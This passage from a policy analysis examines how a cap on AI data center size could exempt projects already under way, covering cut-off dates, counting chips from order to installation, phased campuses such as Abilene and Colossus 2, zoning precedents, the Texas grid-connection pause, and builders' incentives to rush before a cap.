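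Drafters could reduce the unfairness by using two dates. Sites far above the cap would need to have qualified at least a year before the announcement, and sites slightly above it by the day before. The largest sites add the most computing capacity per exemption, so wrongly exempting one of them would do the most harm. The alternative, exempting anyone who can show they didn't know a cap was coming, would bring back the inquiry into motives that a past date was supposed to avoid.

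### Old dates on new plans

A cut-off date in the past has to rely on records that people made for other purposes, before anyone knew they would matter. This protects against some kinds of fraud, since nobody then had a reason to fake a foundation. But the records may not describe the project as it exists today.

In New York's grid queue, a data center's power request can grow and keep its original date. The North Country Data Center's request in St. Lawrence County, dated January 2020, grew from 176 MW at the end of April 2026 to 435 MW a month later, still with the 2020 date. Another request, from December 2022, doubled from 300 to 600 MW in the same month. Changes to existing requests accounted for about 40 percent of the queue's net growth in May.

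This is not improper, and the new figures may simply correct old ones. But if a cap had exempted every request filed before 2023, these two requests could have gained 559 MW of exempt capacity in 2026. An exemption based on a past date should therefore cover only the size on record on that date. If the record gives no size, as when it is a photograph of a foundation, the drafters will need a rule for estimating the size.

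### When builders hear early

Leaks are the hardest problem for a cut-off date set at the announcement. Lawyers, officials and legislators have to know about a cap before the public does, and some of them will tell others. If builders expect the cut-off to be the day of the announcement, a leak will lead them to rush to start construction a few weeks earlier. The government can choose a date before the leak, but it will rarely know exactly when the leak happened, and setting the date even earlier to be safe catches more builders who had heard nothing.

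For AI data centers, it may already be too late to choose a cut-off date that precedes any warning of a cap. The federal moratorium bill has been public since March 2026, so a government that adopted a cap in 2027 would have to set the date in early 2026 or before. Many of the campuses now under construction were only bare land or foundations then, so the exemption would cover little of the unfinished work and would be close to a stop rule in effect.

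Builders would also adapt if governments regularly backdated cut-off dates. A company that expected a cap someday but couldn't predict the cut-off date would have a reason to lay foundations on every site it owned as early as it could afford to. This incentive would always be present, though it would be weaker than the one created by a known deadline, because the cap might never come.

A government that is considering a cap but hasn't decided could publish a short notice now that limits any future exemption to work that exists on the publication date. That date would be in the past by the time the cap arrived, but anyone who started building after it would have been warned. A later government might ignore the notice, and some projects would slow down for a cap that never came. The plan could also leak before publication, but because the notice needs no legislative vote, builders would probably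 have days or weeks to act rather than months.

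## Counting chips that are ordered but not delivered

An exemption for work that exists on a given day is fairly easy to apply to a foundation but harder to apply to chips. On that day, the chips for an unfinished hall may be in a factory, on a truck or in a warehouse, or they may be ordered but not yet made. A cap on computing capacity must define which of these chips count.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. At that price, the 250,000 chips for one building on the hypothetical campus would cost nearly $8 billion. An owner who had ordered them could reasonably argue that the order shows more commitment than a poured foundation does.

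### Why an order is weaker than a foundation

The owner of building C could send its chips to another campus or sell them, which weakens the main argument for letting the owner finish. Zoning law protects builders partly because concrete and trenches are worth little anywhere else, but chips keep most of their value when they are moved. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A buyer with surplus chips should therefore have little trouble reselling them.

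Resale can fail if a new rule also removes the customers. In early 2025, the United States began requiring an export license for the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and for purchases it had already promised to make, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). A facility cap would leave smaller sites free to buy, so losses should be smaller. But if several large countries adopted a cap at once, many owners would sell surplus chips at the same time, and the price would fall.

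The word "order" also covers agreements of very different strength. A firm purchase order obliges the buyer to take the chips and pay for them. A deposit holds a place in the queue, and the seller may have to refund it. A cloud lease gives a company use of chips that someone else owns, and a letter of intent is usually not binding. A seller's expectation of orders is weaker still. Nvidia had hoped for sizable H20 orders in the autumn of 2025, but they never came, and it sold only about $50 million of the chips that quarter, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call.

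A large data center deal can go a long way without a chip order, as a campus in Ohio shows. The developer SB Energy is to build nine buildings there with about 4.25 GW of capacity, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). OpenAI will lease them for 20 years, and with some exceptions they will hold only Nvidia hardware. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion in case its partners fail to pay. At roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the site would hold over four million. However, a lease and a guarantee do not oblige anyone to buy a particular number of chips.

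Drafters could borrow a test from Nvidia's guarantee, which takes effect for each building only when that building is finished and ready for service. Nvidia expects the first building to reach that point in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. If a cap exempted the whole site today because of the leases, it would exempt unfinished buildings that the guarantee does not yet cover.

### How many chips are on the way

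Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers are the best public measure of chips ordered but not delivered, though an indirect one. By 25 October 2026, Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. In October 2025, the figure was $50.3 billion, according to Nvidia's commentary as copied by Boardroom Alpha.

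These are amounts Nvidia owes its suppliers, so they do not show how many chips customers have ordered. The rise also does not mean that nearly eight times as many chips are coming. Nvidia attributes the latest jump mainly to memory it has agreed to buy over several years. It expects to take $69 billion of the total by late January 2027, $203 billion in the next fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after that, and the remaining $26 billion later.

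Nvidia kept 74.8 percent of its $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue after production costs, so the products it sold cost about $29 billion to make. The commitments equal more than three years of production at that pace, though Nvidia expects to grow by about 75 percent next year and would use them up sooner. Whatever happens to a particular campus, Nvidia will have parts to turn into chips and a strong reason to sell them. Under a cap on single sites, many of those chips would go to smaller sites, and only a limit on production or on national totals would reduce their number.

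Adding up contracts is a poor way to measure computing capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* puts Nvidia's total future commitments at $518 billion, while Tom's Hardware puts them at $540 billion. The $540 billion figure matches the sum of the supply commitments, $118 billion in guarantees and $32 billion in agreements with smaller cloud companies. It leaves out the $102 billion that Nvidia has promised to spend on cloud services and data center leases, which the $518 billion figure appears to include.

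Some of that spending could also cause double counting. Nvidia might sell chips to a cloud company and then rent time on them for its own research. The sale and the rental would be two large contracts for the same chips.

Chips can be installed quickly after delivery. Nvidia's largest cloud customers put its newest system, Vera Rubin, into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. This is only possible if the data hall already has power, and Building C might wait years for a grid connection while its chips stay in crates.

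Finding out who bought a chip is also much easier than finding out where it went. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them, but could match only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Most of the rest are probably not hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites. Still, an inspector who starts from sales records will often know who owns the chips without knowing where they are.

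### Five points at which to count

A cap could count a chip at any of five points between the order and the running machine.

| Counting point | What it proves | Main record | How an owner could inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The buyer agreed to purchase | Contract or purchase order | Placing orders it can cancel, or using one order for several sites |
| Payment | Money changed hands | Bank records and audited accounts | Paying refundable deposits, or borrowing from the seller |
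| Manufacture | The chip exists | Factory test records and serial numbers | Counting unfinished parts, or chips without a settled buyer |
| Delivery | The buyer has the chip | Shipping papers and signed receipts | Filling a warehouse, or borrowing chips from a sister company |
| Installation | The chip is in the building | Inspection, network logs and power use | Moving chips in from another site for the count |

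Orders are easy to sign, and they are weak evidence of intent because buyers have other reasons to order early. Nvidia is filling existing purchase orders at the agreed prices even though its costs have risen, and it plans new prices for its next fiscal year. A company that ordered heavily in late 2026 may only have been trying to avoid a price increase.

The buyer named on an order may also not be the company that will use the chips, because some of Nvidia's direct customers are manufacturers that build them into servers for someone else. An inspector therefore can't always identify the users from Nvidia's customer list, even though just four direct customers owed 65 percent of its outstanding invoices in October 2025, according to Game Industry Library. Companies that design their own chips, as Amazon does with Trainium, may have no purchase order for a finished chip, only a contract with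 a factory.

Payment is better evidence that an order is firm, but drafters have to decide how much of an order a partial payment protects. If a 10 percent deposit protects the whole order, a company with $800 million can reserve $8 billion of chips. Protecting only the share paid for would be fairer, but a company that pays on delivery would get no protection for a firm order.

**Manufacture** is hard to fake because few factories can make AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips used for AI, according to Scher and colleagues, and probably only two or three plants support the production process used for most AI chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

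It is hard to say when a chip is finished. The processor and the memory come from different factories, and other workers package them together, test them and build them into servers. Nvidia's reported inventory, $19.8 billion in late 2025, doesn't show how many chips are finished, because it combines raw materials, half-finished work and finished goods. It would be sensible to count a chip once it passes final testing, since it then works and has a serial number.

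Delivery shows that the buyer could use the chip, but not where. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, so a receipt signed at one address is weak evidence of where a chip ended up. The receipt should list serial numbers, which inspectors can look for later.

**Installation** is the only one of the five tests that ties a chip to a particular building. It is also the harshest on an owner whose hall is ready except for a late transformer. If the cap limits what one site may run, I would not relax the test much for that owner, because the uninstalled chips can be resold.

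A treaty with national totals would need all its members to count chips at the same stage. If the exporting state counted chips at the factory and the importing state counted them when its companies ordered them, the same chips would count twice. If both counted chips only at installation, chips awaiting installation would be in neither total. Counting at manufacture without assigning chips to buyers would credit Taiwan with most of the world's new AI computing, although companies elsewhere would use it.

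### When an order is binding

If drafters grant exemptions based on orders, they need to define a binding order. The Montreal Protocol exempted plants already "contracted for" but did not define the phrase. A reasonable test would be whether, by the cut-off date, the buyer could no longer cancel or change the contract without a substantial loss.

The contract should also name the site, and the exemption should end if the chips go elsewhere. Otherwise, companies could trade orders as permits. A company with 250,000 chips on order and no building could sell its contract to the owner of D, who could then claim to have been exempt all along.

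The exemption should also state the total capacity in H100-equivalents. A buyer who orders one generation of chips may later persuade the seller to substitute the next. If the exemption covered only a number of chips or a sum of money, that substitution would give the site computing capacity that wasn't counted on the cut-off date.

Measuring the loss is harder, because an owner can take delivery and resell the chips instead of canceling the order. Suppose C's owner would forfeit a 10 percent deposit, about $780 million, if it canceled. If it instead resold the chips for 97 percent of what it paid, it would lose about $235 million. In a severe shortage it might lose nothing. The test should therefore consider the loss that remains after the owner has tried to sell.

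By that measure, few orders would qualify while chips are scarce. An owner might object that it is losing a business as well as a deposit, since it planned the hall around those chips and may have promised the capacity to customers. That loss is an argument for letting the owner finish the building, but the chips themselves need little protection if other buyers want them.

A contract may also be poor evidence if the buyer and seller share too many interests. Nvidia has $32 billion in agreements with smaller cloud companies, under which it sells them hardware and also takes part of their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. Companies in that position could sign a severe cancellation clause that neither expected to be enforced. A regulator should ask for any side agreements and give less weight to penalties owed to a business partner.

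### What the MIRI draft does with new chips

The most detailed treaty text on this subject is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the development of superintelligence. Article V would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that governments have declared and inspectors can monitor, but the draft does not cap the size of a site.

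Each government would have 120 days from entry into force to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register. The register would list the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would also give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, which the treaty's technical body would have to approve. Broken chips would count as working ones until that body certified their destruction, so an owner couldn't lower the count by reporting chips as broken and keeping them.

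The definition of a cluster includes chips that are simply in the same place. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify. On a plain reading, crated chips in a warehouse would also qualify, so the draft counts chips once they are delivered, even if nobody has installed them.

Article VI covers chips before delivery. Inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through sale and transfer until it is installed in a declared facility. Any production they could not track would have to stop. The agreement would normally allow sales between member states and refuse sales to anyone outside it. The governing council, initially the United States and China, could also limit how many AI chips the world made each year.

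The draft has no rule for orders placed before it takes effect, or for unfinished data centers. Earlier orders would presumably be treated as ordinary transfers. A buyer in a member state would probably get its chips after waiting for approval, but a buyer outside the agreement would probably not get them, even if it had paid in full. The draft also has no rule for shipments already in transit when it takes effect, for which nobody could have given the technical body 14 days' notice.

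This draft's lack of rules on unfinished sites matters less than it would in a facility cap, because an owner could still open a large hall under inspection. The technical body could also require governments to gather their chips into fewer places. Scher and colleagues note that this might mean building more capacity at the declared sites. An empty shell like C could be useful for that. A facility cap would encourage more and smaller sites, so a treaty that combined a cap with consolidation would have to settle which mattered more.

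The 120 days also look optimistic given the schedule in the draft's appendix. Authorities would start monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but finding the smallest covered clusters would take up to two years. By the draft's estimates, 100 H100s could reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 117 days. Someone with a slightly smaller cluster could therefore exceed the limit long before inspectors were due to find it.

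In their notes on Article V, Scher and colleagues consider a staged version that starts with the largest sites. They admit that staging might give states more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centers, but they defend it by arguing that earlier treaties also worked within the limits of what inspectors could check. The companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes the same warning about hidden chips and secret data centers.

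Chips in transit between the factory and the customer seem especially easy to miss. On the first day, they will have left the factory, where inspectors will begin tracking new production, but will not have reached a registered site. Under the draft, inspectors would look for these chips in several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server manufacturers. The records should reveal most large shipments, but they are less likely to reveal a few dozen chips that a distributor resold for cash. Inspectors could also check arrivals against a list of undelivered orders if one were due on the day of signature.

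Two other proposals, both from 2025, overlap with parts of this plan, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre. Koopmanschap and Barten find that both call for a register of chip locations and reports on how owners use their computing capacity, and that Aguirre's also calls for tracking production. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals in all and sort their measures for controlling new chips into eleven categories, from factory inspections to financial intelligence. None of the categories is about orders placed before the agreement.

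### Counting the example campus's chips

On the hypothetical campus, building A is full and building B has half its chips running. The other half arrived last week and are still in crates, and the owner paid for them on delivery. C's owner has signed a binding order for 250,000 H100-equivalents and paid a 10 percent deposit. The factory has finished 100,000 of them but shipped none. D's owner has only a letter of intent. The table counts each building's chips in thousands of H100-equivalents.

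| Counting point | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding order | 250 | 250 | 250 | 0 | 750 |
| Full payment | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Manufacture | 250 | 250 | 100 | 0 | 600 |
| Delivery | 250 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Installation | 250 | 125 | 0 | 0 | 375 |

The highest total is twice the lowest, and looser definitions would widen the gap. If a letter of intent counted as an order, the campus's total would be a million H100-equivalents, including 400,000 that nobody has made yet. If any deposit counted as payment, the second row would rise from 500,000 to 750,000. Counting C's deposit in proportion to the share of the price it covers would raise the row only to 525,000.

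Suppose the cap is 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what 500 MW supports. Counting binding orders would let the owner fill C and exceed the cap by half. Counting manufactured chips would let it fill two-fifths of C. This would be awkward because the owner would have to power and cool a mostly empty hall, and the share it could fill would depend on how much the factory had produced that month.

Counting at payment, delivery or installation would leave C without any exempt chips. The owner could still unpack B's crates, because those chips would only bring the site up to the cap. The owner could sell C's 250,000 chips or send them to smaller sites. C's shell would be much harder to sell, so if C's owner has a good claim to an exemption, it rests on the building.

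## Campuses that are only partly switched on

If an owner's best claim to an exemption is based on its buildings, drafters still have to decide how much of the campus one working building exempts. Within a settled site boundary, a cap could exempt the running load (the power that installed, working chips need), the energized capacity (the power that the live supply can deliver), every building the owner has begun, or the whole plan that officials approved. These four measures give the same number on a finished campus, but on a phased campus they can differ by hundreds of megawatts, and the gap changes every few months.

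### Abilene and Colossus 2, phase by phase

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks each of the eight buildings on the Texas campus. Each has about 103 MW of IT power, for a total of 824 MW. Land clearing for the first two began in May 2024. Building 1 was running by late September 2025 and Building 2 by late December. Buildings 3 and 4 followed around May 2026, and Buildings 5 and 6 by 10 September. Epoch AI estimates that Buildings 7 and 8 were running by 1 November, assuming that Building 8 would take as long as Building 3 had.

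| Day | Running (MW) | Energized (MW) | Begun (MW) | Whole plan (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2026 | 206 | About 206 | 824 | 824 |
| 28 July 2026 | 412 | 412 to 824 | 824 | 824 |
| 1 November 2026 | 824 | 824 | 824 | 824 |

The energized column is the least certain. In January, the site's older substation could feed the first two buildings, and a much larger substation was almost complete. By 28 July, the larger substation looked finished and Buildings 5 to 8 had roofs, but a satellite image can't show whether the power lines to those buildings were live.

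Suppose a 500 MW cap had a cut-off date of 28 July. If it exempted only the running load, the owner could have filled most of Building 5 and left the other three empty. If it exempted every building already begun, the owner could have kept all 824 MW. The difference is 324 MW, slightly more than the capacity of three Abilene buildings. With a cut-off date three months later, both exemptions would have had the same effect.

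Even the running load is hard to establish. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that on 22 April 2026 it moved the estimated start date for Abilene's second 200 MW from the start of April to late May, because a post by Oracle, which owns the chips, implied that this capacity was not yet operating. For a cut-off in mid-April, the earlier estimate would have been twice the site's real load. In September, an Oracle executive said the company had delivered six buildings to its customer. Epoch AI assumes this means the chips were installed and ready to use, but a regulator would want to confirm that with Oracle.

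A cap also shouldn't rely on a single day's meter reading for the running load, since an owner could switch everything on that day. Epoch AI counts the power a facility can draw today, a better basis because it doesn't depend on how busy the chips are.

The approved plan is also uncertain, because officials often approve a campus in pieces. One of Epoch AI's sources for Abilene is an air permit application that covers only Buildings 1 and 2. Abilene would get 206 MW if the cap exempted only what that permit covered, and 824 MW if the cap exempted the developer's full site plan.

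The August 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a campus that divides less neatly into buildings. The site had 239 MW running in October 2025, 490 MW in April 2026 and 946 MW by 15 June. That day, the roof of a third building was half complete, and Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1,531 MW in February 2027. Exempting buildings already begun would then have covered 585 MW more than exempting only the running load. The running load grew by an average of about 45 MW a week between the April and June estimates, so even a small change in the cut-off date could have changed the exempt load by as much as a fair-sized data center uses.

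Colossus 2 also shows why a foundation can be a poor test of whether a data center has been started. Land clearing began next to an existing building, so some of the site's foundations were older than the project. An exemption for buildings with foundations would have to depend on what the owner had meant to put on them, or anyone with an old warehouse could claim to have begun a data center.

Its power supply also complicates the measure of energized capacity. The company installed gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. In September 2025, the site had enough chillers for 200 MW, but the turbines were not fully connected and no chips were running. Epoch AI thinks the site may need mobile coolers as well as permanent ones to reach 1.5 GW. If temporary equipment counted toward energized capacity, an owner could raise the figure by renting generators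 and coolers for a week. A safer measure would count only permanent equipment that can supply a hall continuously.

### When one building earns the right to the next

In York County, South Carolina, the data center company QTS seemed to have a weak claim to finish buildings that existed only on its site plan. New York courts have sometimes been more generous to later phases if the builder planned the whole project as one.

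In the New York Appellate Division's *Telimar Homes, Inc. v. Miller* (1961), a builder bought land for a single housing estate on quarter-acre lots and divided it into four sections to make financing and sales easier. The town approved the first two sections, then raised the minimum lot to half an acre and refused the other two. By then the builder had built roads and started a $260,000 water works big enough for 500 homes, the number the whole tract could hold under the old rule. The court held that the builder had a vested right to all four sections.

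Shared infrastructure was central to the decision. The judges found that the builder would have laid out the water system, roads and drains quite differently if each section had been a separate project. Officials had also known from the start that the sections formed one project, and the builder had already spent substantial sums partly developing the third and fourth.

The builder in *Ellington Construction Corp. v. Zoning Board of Appeals* had an even better claim, because the town had approved the whole project of 31 houses, on condition that the builder work in two sections, nine lots first and then 22. The builder put up seven houses in the first section and installed substantial improvements in the second. The local village then raised the minimum lot size from 22,500 to 35,000 square feet and refused a permit for a house in the second section. New York's Appellate Division ruled for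 the builder in 1989, and the state's highest court affirmed the decision in 1990.

*Ellington* is a useful precedent for data centers because officials had required the builder to work in phases. It would have been unfair for the builder to lose the second section because it had followed instructions to finish the first. A grid operator can likewise tell a campus to connect in stages, and an owner who complies might have completed less by the cut-off date than one who was free to build everything at once.

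The principle extends to buildings on which no work has begun. In a 2015 case summarized by the New York Appellate Digest (2015), a builder had installed infrastructure for an entire approved project but had not finished the mid-rise buildings, and it won the right to complete them. According to the digest, a later owner inherits such a right. A company could therefore buy a half-built campus partly for its exemption.

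But shared works don't always help. In the New York case *Matter of Mar-Vera Corp. v Zoning Bd. of Appeals*, a builder lost its claim to a townhouse lot. Most of the improvements served the whole subdivision and would still be usable if someone developed the lot under the current zoning. In *Telimar*, by contrast, a water works for 500 homes would have been far too large for an estate of half-acre lots.

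This suggests judging a campus by how much value its shared works would lose if the owner had to obey the cap. A road is as useful to a 500 MW site as to a gigawatt site. But a substation built for a gigawatt site would be about twice as large as a 500 MW site needs, so its owner could make an argument like Telimar's. The owner might still be able to sell the spare transformers, which are scarce, and a court should subtract their resale value from the loss.

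A facility cap should probably not follow *Telimar* in full. If a substation could protect every building it was designed to serve, owners would build the substation first so that they could claim a gigawatt of exempt computing after spending a small part of the campus's cost. The stakes also differ, because the town that lost to Telimar had to accept smaller lots, while a government that lost the same argument over a facility cap would have to accept more of the computing it set out to limit.

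Telimar's later history is another reason for caution. According to the *Ellington* opinion, the builder won in 1961 but took no further action on the third and fourth sections, and the tract was in court again in the 1970s. A cap that exempted later phases could set a starting deadline for each one, so an owner who missed the deadline for C would lose the exemption for C but keep the buildings already running.

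An owner who argues that four buildings are one project, so that work on building A protects building D, should not be able to argue that they are four separate sites when megawatts are counted toward the cap.

### The Texas pause at the power connection

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the state's utility regulator and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the main grid, to audit data centers seeking a connection. According to the announcement, no data center project was to move forward until the audit was complete (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026).

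According to Houston Public Media's *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026), the pause in practice exempted data centers under construction that already had approval to connect, as well as those that generated their own power or were in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. A finished data center without approval could therefore have to wait while work continued on a half-built one with approval.

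Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reports that 17 large power users, mostly data centers, had passed every check except the final approval to energize. ERCOT withheld that approval until they had gone through the audit. Together they would eventually draw about 6.6 GW.

The cutoff can also fall within a single campus. An ERCOT notice from 2025 refers to customers receiving approval to energize "in part or in whole", so a campus with approval for its first phase could keep that phase running while the next one waited. Abilene kept growing during the pause, from 412 MW in late July to 618 MW by 10 September, presumably because it had the approvals it needed or could rely on its own gas plant.

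Drawing the line at the power connection helps because a single organization controls it. Another ERCOT notice requires written approval before a utility energizes a new large load that the notice covers. Texas had more trouble with its later freeze on environmental permits. Watchdog groups noticed that some construction permits for data centers were still going through, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The permitting agency then suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and asked for paper applications.

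A facility cap that copied the Texas rule would still have a large gap, because Texas exempted sites that generate their own power. That exemption is reasonable in a rule meant to protect the grid, but in a limit on computing it would exempt a site like Colossus 2 because it has its own turbines. The cap would have to treat all power connections the same, whatever the source.

Drafters would also have to specify which approval counts, since a grid operator gives several. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that by September, ERCOT had provisionally accepted 362 large power users, requesting 191.8 GW, into its first round of connection studies. That is about 29 times the load of the 17 projects waiting at the last step. Not all of the 362 are data centers, and many may never open, but the choice of approval could still greatly change how much load counts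 as approved. The law firm Gibson Dunn's client alert *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) notes that even inclusion in a late-stage stability study does not authorize a project to energize.

An exemption based on the final approval can also be too generous. The 17 projects were expected to take about five years to reach full load. If a cap exempted the full approved load, a campus drawing 100 MW on the cut-off date could grow to a gigawatt years later. Basing the exemption on the equipment switched on by that date would prevent this.

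In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Depp (2026) objects that a freeze treats serious and speculative projects alike. He would separate the two using binding forecasts, deposits that developers forfeit if they make no progress, and construction milestones. The 17 projects held at the last step support his complaint. But milestones only identify owners who are serious about building, and a facility cap has to restrain even serious owners if their sites are very large.

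### The example campus under four measures

On the hypothetical campus, building A is running, B is energized with half its racks running, C is a finished shell and D is only foundations. Each building is designed for 250 MW, and officials approved all four as one plan. The table shows what the owner could run under a 500 MW cap and under a 250 MW cap.

| What the cap exempts | Exempt (MW) | Limit with a 500 MW cap | Limit with a 250 MW cap |
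|---|---|---|---|
| Running load | 375 | 500 | 375 |
| Energized capacity | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Every begun building | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whole approved plan | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Under the 500 MW cap, exempting the running load has the same effect as exempting the energized capacity, because any owner may fill a site up to the cap. Under the 250 MW cap, B may fill its empty racks only if the energized capacity is exempt.

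These figures hold only if exempt megawatts count toward the cap. If the clause were carelessly worded so that the cap "does not apply" to exempt capacity, the owner could argue that its 375 MW of running load was outside the cap and that it could run another 500 MW, for 875 MW in total. Under the energized measure, it could use the same argument to claim the full gigawatt. Drafters can avoid this by limiting the whole site to the cap or the exempt amount, whichever is larger.

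Exempting the buildings the owner has started covers the same capacity as exempting the whole plan only because the owner has poured all four foundations. A year earlier, when C and D were still bare land, exempting the started buildings would have covered 500 MW. Exempting the whole plan would have covered 1,000 MW, if officials had already approved it.

Exempting the whole plan is the hardest choice to defend, because it would protect land where nobody had done any work. Exempting each building already under construction would at least require some work on each, but the owner of D would still get 250 MW after laying only a foundation.

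Exempting only the running load keeps the site smallest, but the owner of B would be tempted to fill the empty half, which already has power and needs only racks. Epoch AI thought three months was enough to fill Abilene's first building with about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, so B's owner could probably fill the empty half in a similar time. Inspectors would have to keep returning to check that it was still empty. Exempting energized capacity would make those checks unnecessary, but it would allow another 125 MW under the 250 MW cap.

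For a cap meant to last, energized capacity looks like the better compromise. It is harder to claim than a foundation, and it doesn't penalize an owner whose chips arrived a week late. But it works only if each hall's energized capacity is recorded at the cut-off date. If the site gets credit for its largest substation instead, D could become exempt as soon as someone ran a cable to it.

### Faster chips in the same hall

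Two campuses near Abilene, with the same chip owner and user, show how much computing an owner could add to an exempt hall just by replacing its chips. The existing campus has roughly 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. A second Oracle and OpenAI campus is under construction 20 kilometers away. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projected in July 2026 that it would have 3.62 million H100-equivalents on 1,400 MW, or about 2,590 per megawatt.

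If the owner refilled the existing campus at the density projected for Shackelford, its computing would more than double, to about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, while its power stayed the same. The projection may be too high, because Epoch AI estimated which chips would be available and how efficient they would be. Even so, a refill could add more computing than many exemptions for unfinished buildings would.

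Owners can fairly reply that every site below a megawatt cap may also install better chips, and that a government that sets its cap in megawatts has accepted that computing will grow. This argument is good for the part of a site that fits under the cap, but less persuasive for the part above it, which is allowed only because the owner had already built it. The owner needs to recover the cost of those halls, but it can do that without doubling their computing.

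One response would be to let the owner replace chips only with the same model. This rule is easy to understand, but manufacturers stop making old chips, and it would keep inefficient machines running. If C became an exempt hall with 250,000 H100-equivalents on 250 MW, new chips at Shackelford's projected density could do the same work on about 97 MW.

A better rule would fix the exempt part's total in H100-equivalents and let the owner choose the chips. On an exempt campus of 750 MW under a 500 MW cap, A and B could upgrade like any other site, but C would stay at 250,000 H100-equivalents even with better chips. The owner could repair C or make it more efficient, but could not add computing power. Someone would have to count C's computing power separately from that of A and B, because otherwise the owner would put its newest chips in C and report them as part of A.

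If the cap is measured in H100-equivalents, the exemption can use the same unit for the whole site. Refilling a hall with new chips would then need no separate rule.

### Moving megawatts between buildings

Suppose a 250 MW cap applies, and the owner of the example campus has a 500 MW exemption covering A and B. The owner now wants to close A, which has the older cooling system, and run C instead. The site would still draw 500 MW.

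If the cap limits only how much computing one site can do, there is little reason to refuse. A hall's position on the campus doesn't make its chips more dangerous, and a newer building may be easier to inspect. A single limit for the whole site would also be simpler to enforce than one for each hall, especially when all four share a substation.

But A would still be there after the owner moved the load to C, so the owner would have three halls ready for chips and permission to use only two. If the government later weakened the cap or stopped checking, the owner could refill A in a few months. Building-by-building exemptions prevent this because they give the owner no reason to finish C.

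A cap could allow the move on condition that the owner first disabled hall A and gave up any spare parts that could restart it. SALT I's replacement rule let old and new launchers overlap for a while, but here the order matters because an overlap would let the owner run both halls at full load and claim that the contractor was slow to dismantle the old one.

An owner could also defeat a poorly written limit by combining chip replacement with moves of exempt capacity. If C's exemption were fixed in H100-equivalents, more efficient chips would leave about 153 MW of its power unused, and an owner free to move those megawatts could use them for more computing in D. When a hall's exemption has a fixed computing limit, the megawatts freed by more efficient chips should therefore lapse.

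Transfers of exempt capacity between sites are much easier to rule out. Under a 500 MW cap, a company with two exempt 750 MW campuses might offer to reduce one to 500 MW and expand the other to 1,000 MW. The national total would stay the same, but the company would have a larger single site than either exemption allowed, which is what the cap is meant to prevent.

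## How large a rush to build each rule invites

Owners can respond to a cap long before it exists. If the owner of the example campus hears in January that a cap may be coming and that any building with a foundation will be exempt, it can pour a fifth foundation in February, whether or not it wants a fifth building. Doing so is the sensible choice if the concrete is cheap enough and the cap likely enough.

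### The builder's sum

Roughly speaking, hurrying pays when the probability of a cap times the value of the exempt capacity is greater than the cost of the qualifying act. A more exact version allows for the fact that the builder wastes its money only if no cap arrives:

*probability of a cap × value of the exemption > probability of no cap × money wasted*

If a cap is unlikely, the probability of no cap is close to one, and the two versions give nearly the same answer.

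An exemption is worth less than the data center it covers, because an owner without one could still put the same chips in several smaller sites. Its value is the extra profit, after construction costs, from running the chips together on one large site.

The figures below are illustrative. At the chip price used earlier, the chips for one megawatt cost about $31 million. If they make up three quarters of the total, everything else costs about $10 million. The other assumptions are guesses, chosen to show how the sum works:

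- An exemption brings $4 million of extra profit per megawatt.
- Money costs 8 percent a year.
- A chip deposit is 10 percent of the price, and the seller refunds it after a year.
- A foundation costs $0.3 million per megawatt and is worthless if nobody builds on it.
- A finished shell costs $2 million, and the owner can recover half by finding another use for it.
- An energized hall without chips costs $10 million, and the owner can recover 70 percent, since turbines and transformers resell well.

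The table separates speculators, who have no use for the work unless a cap comes, from early builders, who would have done the same work a year later anyway. If no cap comes, an early builder has lost only a year's interest on the cost of the work. The break-even figure is how probable a cap must be for hurrying to pay.

| Qualifying act | Spent per MW | Speculator's waste | Speculator's break-even | Early builder's waste | Early builder's break-even |
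|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip deposit | $3.1m | $0.25m | 6% | $0.25m | 6% |
| Foundation | $0.3m | $0.3m | 7% | $0.02m | Under 1% |
| Finished shell | $2m | $1m | 20% | $0.16m | 4% |
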